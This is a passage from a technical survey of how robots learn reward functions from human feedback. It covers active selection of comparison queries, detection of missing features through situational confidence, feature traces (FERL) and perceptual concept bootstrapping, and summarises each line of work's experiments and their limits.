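Ideally, the robot would plan a whole series of questions, with each one depending on the answers so far. That is intractable in general, so the robot picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. The 2019 paper claimed a guarantee that a series chosen this way could not fall too far behind the best possible series. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues wrote in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that information gain has no such guarantee. The earlier proof relied on questions overlapping, so that each adds less when the robot has already asked others. A robot that adapts to the answers needs a stronger version of this property, which information gain lacks, so the case for choosing questions by information gain is mostly experimental.

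The robot also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The robot stops when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its information gain. The designer has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time. In one experiment, the penalty was lower for pairs that differed mainly in a single feature, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. Basu and colleagues had suspected this when their participants became more consistent.

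### Tests of the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the rules with simulated humans on four tasks: a simple mathematical system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They sampled 100 true rewards and let the robot choose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs. The robot learned significantly faster with information gain on every task, as measured by the cosine between the true and learned weights.

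They also tried letting the simulated person answer "about equal". This made wrong answers less common and helped volume removal, since two identical trajectories no longer got the highest score. The robot still learned faster with information gain. Information gain also led to considerably fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Much of the difference in wrong answers between the two methods therefore comes from volume removal asking unusually hard questions.

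Fifteen people then answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 did so with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They were more often unable to tell the two options apart with volume removal, significantly so in both simulations. At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw one trajectory planned from each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

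Every question in the study was a comparison of two trajectories, so differences in question type didn't confound the test of selection. But nobody in the study answered randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how much people gain from selection itself.

### Starting from a demonstration

A robot that begins with no idea of the reward spends many comparisons finding roughly the right region of weights. Palan and colleagues used a demonstration to get there faster, in a method called DemPref. The demonstrations set the initial belief, which the comparisons then refine:

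$$b^0(\theta)\propto P(\theta)\,\exp\left(\beta^D\,\theta^\top\sum_{\tau^D}\Phi(\tau^D)\right)$$

The sum runs over the demonstrations τ^D, and β^D measures how reliable they are. A low β^D keeps the initial belief broad, so later answers can easily correct it.

The formula leaves out the Boltzmann model's sum over alternative trajectories, so it is easy to compute, but its result depends on where each feature has its zero. In the mug example, the wide, level path has a total of zero on both features, so the exponential equals 1 for every θ and the robot learns nothing from the demonstration. With the full Boltzmann model, the same demonstration raised the robot's belief that both features matter, to 47 percent.

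Palan and colleagues tested the method with simulated humans on driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a Fetch arm, choosing the comparisons by volume removal. With one demonstration, the robot needed 10 comparisons to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching. On the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of those demonstrations, which made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

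In a variant, the first question includes the demonstration as a third option. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the best one becomes the third option in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In that case, 10 such questions on the landing task worked about as well as 20 ordinary comparisons.

Those results measure the gain over comparisons alone. To measure the gain over demonstrations alone, Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The two methods had produced about equally accurate rewards in simulation, but participants judged that the real robot did the task better when trained with comparisons, and they would rather use that system again (p = 0.0201 for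 both).

The main reason seems to be that the demonstrations were bad. Participants steered the arm from a keyboard, and many found this difficult. The robot often learned from their demonstrations to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test scene, the obstacle was closer than in training, and the robot sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. Like the low shelf in the mug example, this scene forced a trade-off that the training scene had not.

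It is unclear whether the gain would be as large if people guided the arm by hand. The study also does not separate the effect of active selection from the effect of the kind of input. Ratings were the only measure, and participants did not find the new system significantly easier (p = 0.297). The robot needed about 45 seconds to compute each comparison, or about 11 minutes of waiting over 15 comparisons.

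The 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues combined demonstrations with information gain and argued that the demonstrations should come first. A demonstration that the robot didn't choose is worth the same whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it. This argument clearly holds for a single question. For a longer series, the proof also assumes that picking the best next question each time leads to a better series overall, which isn't guaranteed and may not be true. Still, starting with demonstrations is natural and matches how the comparisons saved effort in the earlier simulations.

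### What the person learns from a question

All these rules are based only on what the robot learns from the answer. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that people also draw conclusions from the questions. Suppose a robot has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a high path with a low one while both put the dishes in the wrong place, because the question is only meant to find out about height. The person would reasonably think the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot choose questions that also show the person what it has learned, even though it may learn less from each answer. In this example, both paths would end at the right shelf and differ only in height, so the person can see whether the teaching is working.

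### What the robot should be certain about

A robot that chooses questions to maximize information gain about θ may spend them on uncertain weights that never affect its behavior. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to choose questions. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, steers comparisons toward underspecified features, and some systems since 2023 have let a language model choose the question.

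In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) aim for a good policy. In their example, a robot collects food for a person but has time for only a few steps. It doesn't know how much the person likes a cherry, a pear, an apple or corn. Only two routes could be best, and both collect the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

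To find such questions in general, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It draws several rewards from its belief and computes a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which it is most uncertain about the difference in total reward.
3. It asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

With Ĝ(π) for the robot's belief about the total reward of a policy, the question is

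$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\ I\left(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,q\mid Q\right)$$

Lindner and colleagues tested this in simulated corridors, where a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The robot could ask for ratings of short clips of its motion. The table shows the regret after 20 questions. Regret is how much less reward the learned policy earned than a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the robot chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
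|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with the policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better here than choosing them at random. The information-gain questions covered the whole corridor, including parts that didn't matter for improving the policy. The robot that asked about policies learned a much better policy, though not necessarily a more accurate reward overall.

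The advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving simulator with linear rewards, the new rule was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Across eight standard simulated control tasks with neural rewards and 1,400 comparisons each, it was better on average but worse than random selection on a few. It is also slow, because the robot has to compute new policies as it learns. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. All the answers in these experiments were simulated.

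A robot that asks only what it needs for one environment may also be unprepared for the next. For example, if it learned at an open table, it would have no reason to ask about the trade-off under the low shelf. Lindner and colleagues note that their method may not be the best choice for learning a reward that generalizes.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by letting the designer specify which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how similarly two rewards behave, for example whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. These trajectories can come from the place where the robot will work. If the arm will never get near a seated person there, the weight on closeness to people hardly affects the ranking, and the robot needn't ask about it.

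The robot then asks the question after which it expects the remaining candidates to agree most:

$$\arg\max_Q\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[P(q\mid Q,\theta)\,P(q\mid Q,\theta')\,f(\theta,\theta')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta''}\left[P(q\mid Q,\theta'')\right]}$$

For each possible answer, the numerator gives most weight to pairs of candidates that both predicted it. These pairs would remain likely after that answer, and the question scores well if the candidates in each pair behave alike. The robot can calculate this score from its current belief, whereas Lindner and colleagues compute a policy for every candidate. Ordinary information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a candidate's probability after the answer.

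Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f with simulated humans, learning the reward in one setting and evaluating it in another. In one task, a robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about motions of one model of arm, and the researchers evaluated the reward on a different model. Another task used synthetic trajectories with 15 features. In the third, which used online comments, the learner asked about posts on veterinary questions and was tested on posts about philosophy. On all three tasks, rewards learned with the new rules transferred better than those learned with information gain, by up to 85 percent according to the paper.

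But the designer has to know where the robot will work and what counts as similar behavior. The obvious choice of f also isn't always the best. On the comments, an f based on predicting people's answers eventually beat one based on rankings, even when the researchers measured success by rankings.

Most of these methods assume a short list of features, because the robot has to draw many candidate rewards from its belief to calculate the gain. This is easy with seven weights but hard with the thousands in a neural network. A common workaround is to train a few networks separately, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but training them all takes time.

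Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, developed a faster method called PreferenceEKF. It relies on earlier findings that a network can often learn a task by changing its weights in relatively few directions. The method first trains the network briefly on a few answered comparisons and finds the main directions in which its weights moved. After that, it describes the whole network by a short vector z:

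$$\theta=Az+\theta_*$$

Here θ_* contains the weights after the brief training, and the columns of A are the directions (200 in the main experiments). The robot keeps a Gaussian belief over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. To score a question, the robot draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full network, and applies the same information-gain formula as for linear rewards.

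Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons each. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers at least as well as the others and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. They also compared information gain with two other rules for selecting questions, one based on disagreement between the sampled networks and one based on entropy. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods.

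Better predictions did not lead to better behavior. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method the robot had used, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The main experiments used small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and simulated answers. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted those answers well. They attribute this to differences between the people, which a Gaussian belief can't represent because it has only one peak.

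## Detecting a missing feature and teaching it by moving the arm, 2018 to 2022

The rules for choosing questions all assume that some setting of the weights is right. If the robot has no tilt feature, even the best comparison can only help it pick among rewards that ignore tilt. Haug and colleagues had shown how much a missing feature can hurt the robot's performance, but a robot can't calculate their teaching risk itself. Between 2018 and 2022, a group at the University of California, Berkeley developed a way for the robot to detect from the person's behavior that a feature is missing, and then a way for the person to teach the robot that feature.

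### When no weights fit the person's behavior

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) introduced the detection method for corrections, in which a person pushes the arm as it moves. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to demonstrations, where the method is easier to follow.

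Their starting point is that keeping a belief over the weights doesn't protect the robot against a missing feature. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if every candidate set of weights explains the person's behavior badly, the robot still shifts its belief toward the least bad one, without checking whether any of them is right.

Their solution was to stop treating β, the Boltzmann model's measure of consistency, as a constant. The robot estimates it together with the weights:

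$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

If some weights explain the demonstration well, the robot assigns most of the probability to those weights combined with a high β. If no weights explain it well, the person seems to be acting at random under any of them, and the robot assigns most of the probability to low values of β. Bobu and colleagues call β, used this way, the robot's situational confidence. They fix the length of the weight vector θ at 1 because otherwise the robot couldn't distinguish low confidence from small weights.

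In the mug example, suppose the seated person has moved their chair, and the only path that keeps the mug well away from them is the tilted one over the laptop. The demonstrator takes that path. The robot has features for the laptop and for tilt but none for distance to people, and it begins with equal belief in its three explanations. The table compares a robot that fixes β at 1 with one that considers 0.1, 1 and 10 equally likely. (The weights are those of the earlier example, without rescaling.)

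| Explanation | Belief before | After, with β fixed at 1 | After, with β unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop matters | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| Only tilt matters | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| Both matter | 33% | 11% | 28% |

The first robot has nearly ruled out "both matter" because of a demonstration that had nothing to do with the laptop or tilt. The second robot's beliefs about the weights have barely changed, and it now assigns 83 percent probability to the lowest β. It could ignore the demonstration, or stop and ask the person what they meant.

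Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's three features were how efficient the motion was, how far the cup was from the table and how close it came to the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its belief was spread evenly over all the weights and its confidence was low.

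Two other cases went less well. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. A missing feature can therefore go undetected when it is correlated with a known one.

The other case produced something like a false alarm. People had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot already had a feature for this. That feature was the distance to the table added up over the whole path, so the best path under the robot's model drops straight down and then slides along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. The robot's mathematical definition didn't match what they meant by "close to the table", and a single demonstration of this kind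 left it unsure of the weights, although all 12 together led it to the right ones.

### Comparing a push with the most efficient push

The robot can take its time over a demonstration, but it has to respond to a push while the task is still going on. Checking every combination of θ and β would take too long, so Bobu and colleagues found a way to estimate β for a push without knowing the weights. They assume that people don't push harder than they need to. The estimate takes three steps:

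1. The robot works out how the push would change the rest of its trajectory, by spreading the displacement smoothly along it, and calculates the feature totals of the changed trajectory.
2. It searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same totals.
3. It compares the effort of the two pushes.

If the person pushed much harder than they needed to for the same change in the features the robot knows about, they were probably trying to change something else.

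In the model, the probability of a push u depends on β as follows:

$$P(u\mid\beta)\propto\beta^{k/2}\,e^{-\beta\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here u\* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, k is the number of components in a push, and λ measures how much the person minds the effort. The exponential favors a low β when the gap between the two pushes is large, while the factor in front favors a high one. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the value at which they balance:

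$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

In an invented example, a push has just two components, down and sideways, and the robot's only feature is height above the table, which sideways motion doesn't affect. If the person pushes down with strength 1 and sideways with strength 0.3, the squared effort is 1.09. A straight push down would have needed 1, so the gap is 0.09, and with λ at 1 the confidence is about 11. If the sideways strength is 4 instead, the gap is 16 and the confidence is 0.06. A robot using an ordinary method would infer from this second push that the person wants the cup lower, but the low confidence indicates that most of the push had another purpose.

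These numbers can't be interpreted on their own because they depend on the choice of λ. To calibrate them, Bobu and colleagues had another 12 people push the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers knew which feature each person was trying to correct, so they could recalculate the confidence with and without that feature in the robot's model. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). People often changed several features by accident, so the researchers made a separate estimate for each one.

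From these measurements, the robot can calculate the probability p that a new push is about something it knows. It then updates its weights by

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\,p\,\left(\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)\right)$$

where τ is the trajectory the robot had planned, τ_H is the trajectory after the push, and α sets the size of the step. The weights here are costs, so the weight on a feature goes up when the push reduces that feature. With p at 1, this is the rule that earlier methods applied to every push. With p at 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

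A third group of 12 people then corrected the robot while it was learning. In some tasks it carried a cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person worked with a robot that treated every push as reliable and with one that estimated its confidence, without knowing which was which. When the robots had the relevant feature, they did about equally well (p = 0.9991 for the difference). When they lacked it, the robot that estimated its confidence ended significantly closer to the desired behavior (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with that robot (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think it was better at understanding or completing the task.

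That last result makes sense because the robot could only avoid learning the wrong thing. If it had no feature for the cup's angle, it never learned to hold the cup upright.

The method also can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of the person, because a clumsy push and a push about something the robot has no feature for both look inefficient. It works best when the robot has only a few features. With a flexible reward such as a neural network, some setting of the weights can explain almost any single input, so the robot would need many varied inputs to detect a missing feature.

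### What a feature trace is

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The method starts from a low-confidence push and adds the new feature to the robot's list. In a longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues also used FERL to teach a reward from scratch.

With a feature trace, a person can teach the robot a feature without giving exact numerical values. The person moves the arm from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, without letting the value rise along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the gripper above its middle and move it outward, stopping at the distance where they no longer mind. To teach tilt, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.

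The point where a trace stops can also carry information. The researchers wanted the robot to stay farther away in front of a person than at their side, so they made the traces in front longer.

A trace includes states that a good demonstration leaves out. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee will avoid the laptop, so the robot never sees a state above it, whereas a trace begins there. A demonstration also combines everything the person cares about, so the robot has to learn both the features and how the person trades them off. With a trace, the robot has to learn only one feature, and the trace shows how that feature changes from each state to the next.

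The person needs to vary the traces, because ten copies of the same motion would be no more useful than one. For the laptop, the person should move the arm outward in several directions, starting from several heights.

### Turning traces into a feature

The robot represents the new feature as a small neural network φ_ψ, where ψ stands for the network's weights. The network takes in the raw state and outputs one number. To train it, the robot breaks each trace into pairs of states. If s comes before s′ in a trace, s should have the higher value. The network's prediction is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the feature values of two states, so it depends only on the difference between them:

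$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi_\psi(s)-\phi_\psi(s'))}}$$

The ordering loss penalizes the network when it gives a low probability to the correct order:

$$L_{ord}=-\sum_{(s,s')}\log P(s\succ s')$$

If a trace has three states and the network gives them the values 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities for the three pairs are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the loss is 0.75. If it gives them 0, 1 and 2, the loss rises to 4.75. Training therefore pushes the values into the right order. Because the formula uses probabilities, a trace can contain a few states in the wrong order without ruining the feature.

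The ordering loss compares only states within the same trace. The network could assign values from 5 down to 4 along one trace and from 1 down to 0 along another, and get both orders right. It would then rate the edge of the laptop's surroundings in one direction as worse than the middle of the laptop in another. To prevent this, the robot also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. A second loss applies to pairs of starts and pairs of ends:

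$$L_{equiv}=-\sum_{(s,s')}\left[\log P(s\succ s')+\log P(s'\succ s)\right]$$

This loss is smallest when the two states have equal values, which makes both probabilities 0.5. Two starts that both have the value 2 give a loss of 1.39, while starts with the values 2 and 0 give 2.25. The robot trains the network on the sum of the two losses, with the second multiplied by a factor λ (unrelated to the λ in the confidence formula).

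A few traces produce many pairs. In the 2022 experiments, a trace had 31 states on average, and the number of ways to choose two of them is

$$\binom{31}{2}=\frac{31\times30}{2}=465$$

Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs. Pairing their starts gives 45 equivalence pairs and pairing their ends gives another 45, for a total of 90. Because there were so few equivalence pairs, they tended to have little effect on training, and the network assigned different start and end values to different traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore repeated each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the 90 pairs roughly the influence of 4,500.

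The person has told the robot somewhat less than the large number of pairs suggests, because the order of 31 states follows from the 30 comparisons between neighbors, and neighboring states are often nearly identical. Still, 30 comparisons from one movement of the arm is many more than the single comparison a preference query provides.

Some features don't fit the assumption that every trace runs from the highest value to the lowest. For example, a person may dislike the arm passing over either of two objects, but dislike it less when the arm passes between them. A trace that starts between the objects begins partway down the scale. The person can give the start or end a value as a percentage of the feature's range. If a trace starts at 60 percent, the robot adds 40 percent of the range to that state's value before comparing it with the starts of other traces. The 2021 version used ratings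 from 0 to 10 for the same purpose.

Finally, the robot rescales the feature, so that its weight in the reward can be compared with the others.

### Adding one feature, or starting with none

In the online version, the robot already has some features and is carrying out a task when the person pushes it:

1. The robot estimates its confidence from the start of the push.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot updates its existing weights and carries on.
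3. If it is below the threshold, the robot pauses and asks for feature traces.
4. It trains a new feature on the traces and adds it to the list with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the original push, which it can now interpret, and uses it to update the weight on the new feature.
6. It plans a new trajectory and continues from where it was before the teaching began.

In the mug example, a robot without a tilt feature could not at first explain the person's push. After a few traces, it could detect that the push had reduced tilt and would put a weight on tilt, so the person wouldn't have to push again. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person, having just made the correction, knows which feature it was meant to change.

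The offline version starts with no features. The person teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates the whole task. The robot uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the features' weights from these demonstrations. It has only a few weights to learn, so one to three demonstrations were enough in the experiments.

### How well people could teach features

Bobu and colleagues first did the teaching themselves, using a real seven-joint arm. They taught six features: distance to the table, tilt of a coffee cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a movable laptop whose test position was not in the training data, closeness to a person, and the two-object feature described above. They recorded 20 traces for each feature, except the movable-laptop and two-object features, which had 40 each. They then trained networks on subsets of the traces and compared each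 learned feature with the correct one in 10,000 states, many far from any trace.

The learned features were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001), and most improved with more traces. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. The feature for two objects was the hardest to learn. After ten traces, the network had learned roughly where the objects were but not the finer differences between passing over them and passing between them.

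The network had trouble with that feature partly because of its input. The positions of the robot's joints are strongly correlated, and with so little data, the network can easily learn to rely on the wrong ones. When the researchers gave it only the positions of the gripper and the two objects (nine numbers instead of 27), it learned the finer structure. Even in the main experiments, they trained each feature on positions only or orientations only, because using both made some features much worse. The robot therefore got some help from people who already knew what kind of feature it was learning. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientations was right about 85 percent of the time.

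Bobu and colleagues then tested whether people who hadn't designed the method could use it. Because of the pandemic, they ran the study in a simulator, where 12 participants dragged the arm with a mouse. The participants watched an instruction video, practiced on one feature and saw what the robot had learned from them. They then taught it three more features, with ten traces for each: distance to the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

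The novices' features were less accurate than the experts', but much closer to them than to untrained networks. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.0964), but with 12 people that is only weak evidence that the two groups were equally good, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim they were. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found it hard to make them with a mouse. Those who taught better than average on all three features were more confident in their teaching before they saw the results, so people seem to have some sense of whether their traces are good.

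All 12 participants had a technical background, and 11 were men. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like. In a kitchen, a person would have to work out which feature was missing themselves. They might push the cup away because something feels wrong, without being able to say that it is too close to the laptop.

### Traces against demonstrations

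The main comparison was with deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations and has to form its own features. To give this method good demonstrations, the researchers recorded them on the real arm from varied starting points, focusing some on single features and others on combinations.

In the online version, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was the laptop in one task, the table in another and the person in the third. One of the known features had no effect on the true reward, to test whether the robot would learn to ignore it. The network that learned from demonstrations also had access to the known features.

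FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than those learned from demonstrations at every amount of data, from one trace or demonstration up to ten (p < 0.0001). FERL's rewards improved steadily with more traces, while the others did not improve consistently with more demonstrations and varied a lot depending on which ones the network was trained on. The robot also behaved better when it planned with FERL's rewards (p = 0.0001).

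Rewards built on features that the novices taught in the simulator were still significantly more accurate than those of the competing method (p < 0.0001), which learned entirely from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Experts still supplied the pushes that set the weights, because pushes would have been very difficult to give with a mouse.

In the offline tests, both methods started with no features. The true reward depended on the table alone, on the table and the laptop, or on the table, the laptop and the person. The table below shows the most data each method received. The numbers of states are calculated from the average lengths.

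| Features in the true reward | FERL | States | Demonstrations only | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 374 | 10 demonstrations | 640 |
| Two | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 748 | 20 demonstrations | 1,280 |
| Three | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,122 | 30 demonstrations | 1,920 |

With expert traces, FERL learned more accurate rewards overall, but the two methods nearly tied on the task where only distance to the table mattered. Given enough demonstrations, the network learned a good reward for that task, and the robot behaved just as well with it. Distance to the table is a single coordinate, so teaching it as a separate feature can add little. Across all three tasks, the difference in behavior wasn't statistically significant. It became significant when Bobu and colleagues left out the one-feature task and reran the test, which was a reasonable check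 but one they chose after seeing the first result.

With novice traces, the offline advantage disappeared. Rewards built entirely from the participants' features were not reliably better than those learned from expert demonstrations, and the method had no statistically significant effect.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the simulator explains the offline result, since it is hard to judge distances and draw three-dimensional motions on a flat screen. They also note that the other method benefited from expert data from a real arm. Both explanations are plausible, but the same handicaps applied in the online test, where FERL still won. The online robot learned only one noisy feature and could combine it with features that were already exact, while the offline robot built its reward from up to three noisy ones. The errors probably add up, in which case FERL would be safer for extending a list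 of features than for replacing it. A study with novices guiding a real arm would help settle this.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The researchers gave the demonstrations-only method more states, but the number of states doesn't show how long the teaching took. A trace is about half as long as a demonstration, yet the person still has to move the arm to a new starting position, think about which direction to cover next and make the motion. Counted as separate motions, FERL needed slightly more in the offline tests: 11, 22 and 33, against 10, 20 and 30. If most of the effort goes into setting up each motion, the two methods cost about the same. Nobody timed them, and no participant taught with both, so the experiments show that FERL learns more from a given number of recorded states and leave open whether it saves people any time. (The 2021 paper gives the average trace as 39 states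 instead of 31, which is still well below a demonstration's 61.)

The expert demonstrations also make the novice results hard to interpret. They put FERL at a disadvantage, which makes its success in the online test more impressive, but the study never compared novices' traces with novices' demonstrations. People who struggle to draw a trace with a mouse would probably struggle to demonstrate a whole task with one, and nobody knows which method this would affect more.

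The two methods also differed in the form of the reward. FERL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, which was exactly true in these experiments, while the other method had to search a much larger set of possible rewards. Bobu and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the other method, which learned a weighted sum of up to ten random features, and it did worse. But random features are not a substitute for the right ones, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the traces and how much from the simpler form of the reward. In practice the two go together, since a weighted sum only works if the robot has good features.

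The comparison also starts with the robot already missing a feature and the person ready to teach it. Neither paper reports how often the robot asks for a feature it doesn't need or fails to ask for one it does. The earlier tests with demonstrations suggest that the robot could ask needlessly when a person's motion is clumsy, and could fail to ask when the missing feature is correlated with a known one. FERL also doesn't check what the robot has learned, so if the traces are poor, the robot adds a bad feature to its list and uses it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could check whether the new feature makes the person's input easier to explain, or show the person what it has learned and let them accept or reject it.

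### Who decides where a trace starts

In FERL, the robot decides when to ask for a trace, but the person decides where to start, which way to go and where to stop. The gains over demonstrations therefore do not come from active selection by the robot. They may come partly from the choices the researchers made as expert users, since they knew how the algorithm worked and planned their traces to cover the space well.

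Both papers propose active selection as future work. The robot could train several networks on the traces so far, find states where their predictions of the feature differ, and ask for a trace that starts there. If all the laptop traces had gone to the left, for example, the predictions would probably differ for states on the right. This would help most with complicated features, for which people may not know which traces are useful.

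It is unclear whether anyone has since tested this with feature traces. Merker and colleagues tested targeted requests for demonstrations in 2026, so their results don't show how much a robot would gain by choosing where traces start.

Better starting points wouldn't help with every feature. A person may recognize a comfortable robot motion when they see it but not know how to guide the arm so that comfort steadily increases. Features that switch on and off, such as a strict rule never to enter some area, are also awkward to trace. Later methods require less physical guidance because people judge which motions are alike or describe in words what the robot should pay attention to.

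## Questions answered by looking, 2022 to 2023

A person gives a feature trace by guiding the robot's arm. In the two methods below, the person mostly just judges a scene or some motions shown in a simulator. Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping teaches the robot one named concept at a time, as traces do. Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL) teaches it all the features together, without anyone having to name them.

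### Labeling a simple scene to train on a complicated one

FERL's features took exact object positions as input, but a robot in a kitchen has to work from its camera. A depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces in its view. If a kettle stands in front of a mug, many of the mug's points will be missing. Programs that estimate an object's pose (its position and orientation) from such data often do poorly when the object is partly hidden or unfamiliar. A network can learn a concept directly from point clouds, but it needs thousands of labeled examples, which is a lot to ask of a user.

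Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, found a way to get by with a few hundred. A concept in their work is a function that gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly some property of the objects holds, such as "near" or "upright". The robot trains in a simulator, which contains the exact pose of every object and its bounding box, the box that just fits around it. The robot won't have this information in the kitchen, but it can use it during training:

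1. The person labels some simulated scenes with 1 if the concept holds and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The robot trains a small network to predict these labels from the poses and bounding boxes.
3. The simulator generates 80,000 more scenes at random, and the small network labels them all.
4. The simulator also produces the point cloud that a camera would record in each scene, and the robot trains a larger network to predict the label from the point cloud.
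5. In the real kitchen, the robot uses only the larger network.

This works because the label belongs to the scene and not to any particular description of it. If s is the scene, o_l the short description and o_h the point cloud, then a perfect pair of networks would satisfy

$$\phi^*(s)=\phi_l(o_l)=\phi_h(o_h)$$

where φ\* is the concept the person has in mind. But nobody checks the 80,000 labels, so if the small network has misunderstood the concept, the larger one will learn the same mistake.

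Bobu and colleagues tested the method on nine spatial concepts, with a simulated human answering the questions. After 500 answers, the larger network classified at least 80 percent of test scenes correctly for most concepts, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also trained a network of the same kind only on the point clouds of the scenes the simulated human had labeled. That network eventually reached about 70 percent on the three concepts that depend mainly on where the objects are, such as "near". It did no better than guessing on the other six, which also depend on an object's shape and which way it faces.

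They also had the robot use each concept to choose a new pose for an object, starting from scenes where the concept didn't hold. With bootstrapping, more than half of the new poses satisfied the true concept, while for several concepts the direct network barely passed 10 percent. Finding a good pose is probably harder than classifying a scene because the robot searches for the pose with the network's highest output, which may be wrong.

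The robot had chosen many of the 500 questions itself, so part of this gain could have come from better questions. To check, the researchers trained the direct network on the same chosen questions. The network improved on the simple concepts but still failed on the other six, so most of the gain on those six came from the automatic labeling.

### What the answers cost

The small network trains quickly, so the robot can retrain it after every 100 answers and use it to choose the next 100 questions. This made it practical to compare several kinds of question and several ways of choosing them. The researchers adapted the kinds of question from Cakmak and Thomaz's 2012 study. In a demonstration query, the person arranges objects the robot has picked and labels the result, while in a label query they only label a scene the robot has arranged. The feature queries are three general questions asked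 once per concept: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute poses or only their relative pose, and whether their sizes matter. The robot uses the answers to drop inputs the small network doesn't need.

Those three answers sped up learning for all nine concepts, whichever other kind of question the robot asked. They also required by far the least effort of any answers in the study.

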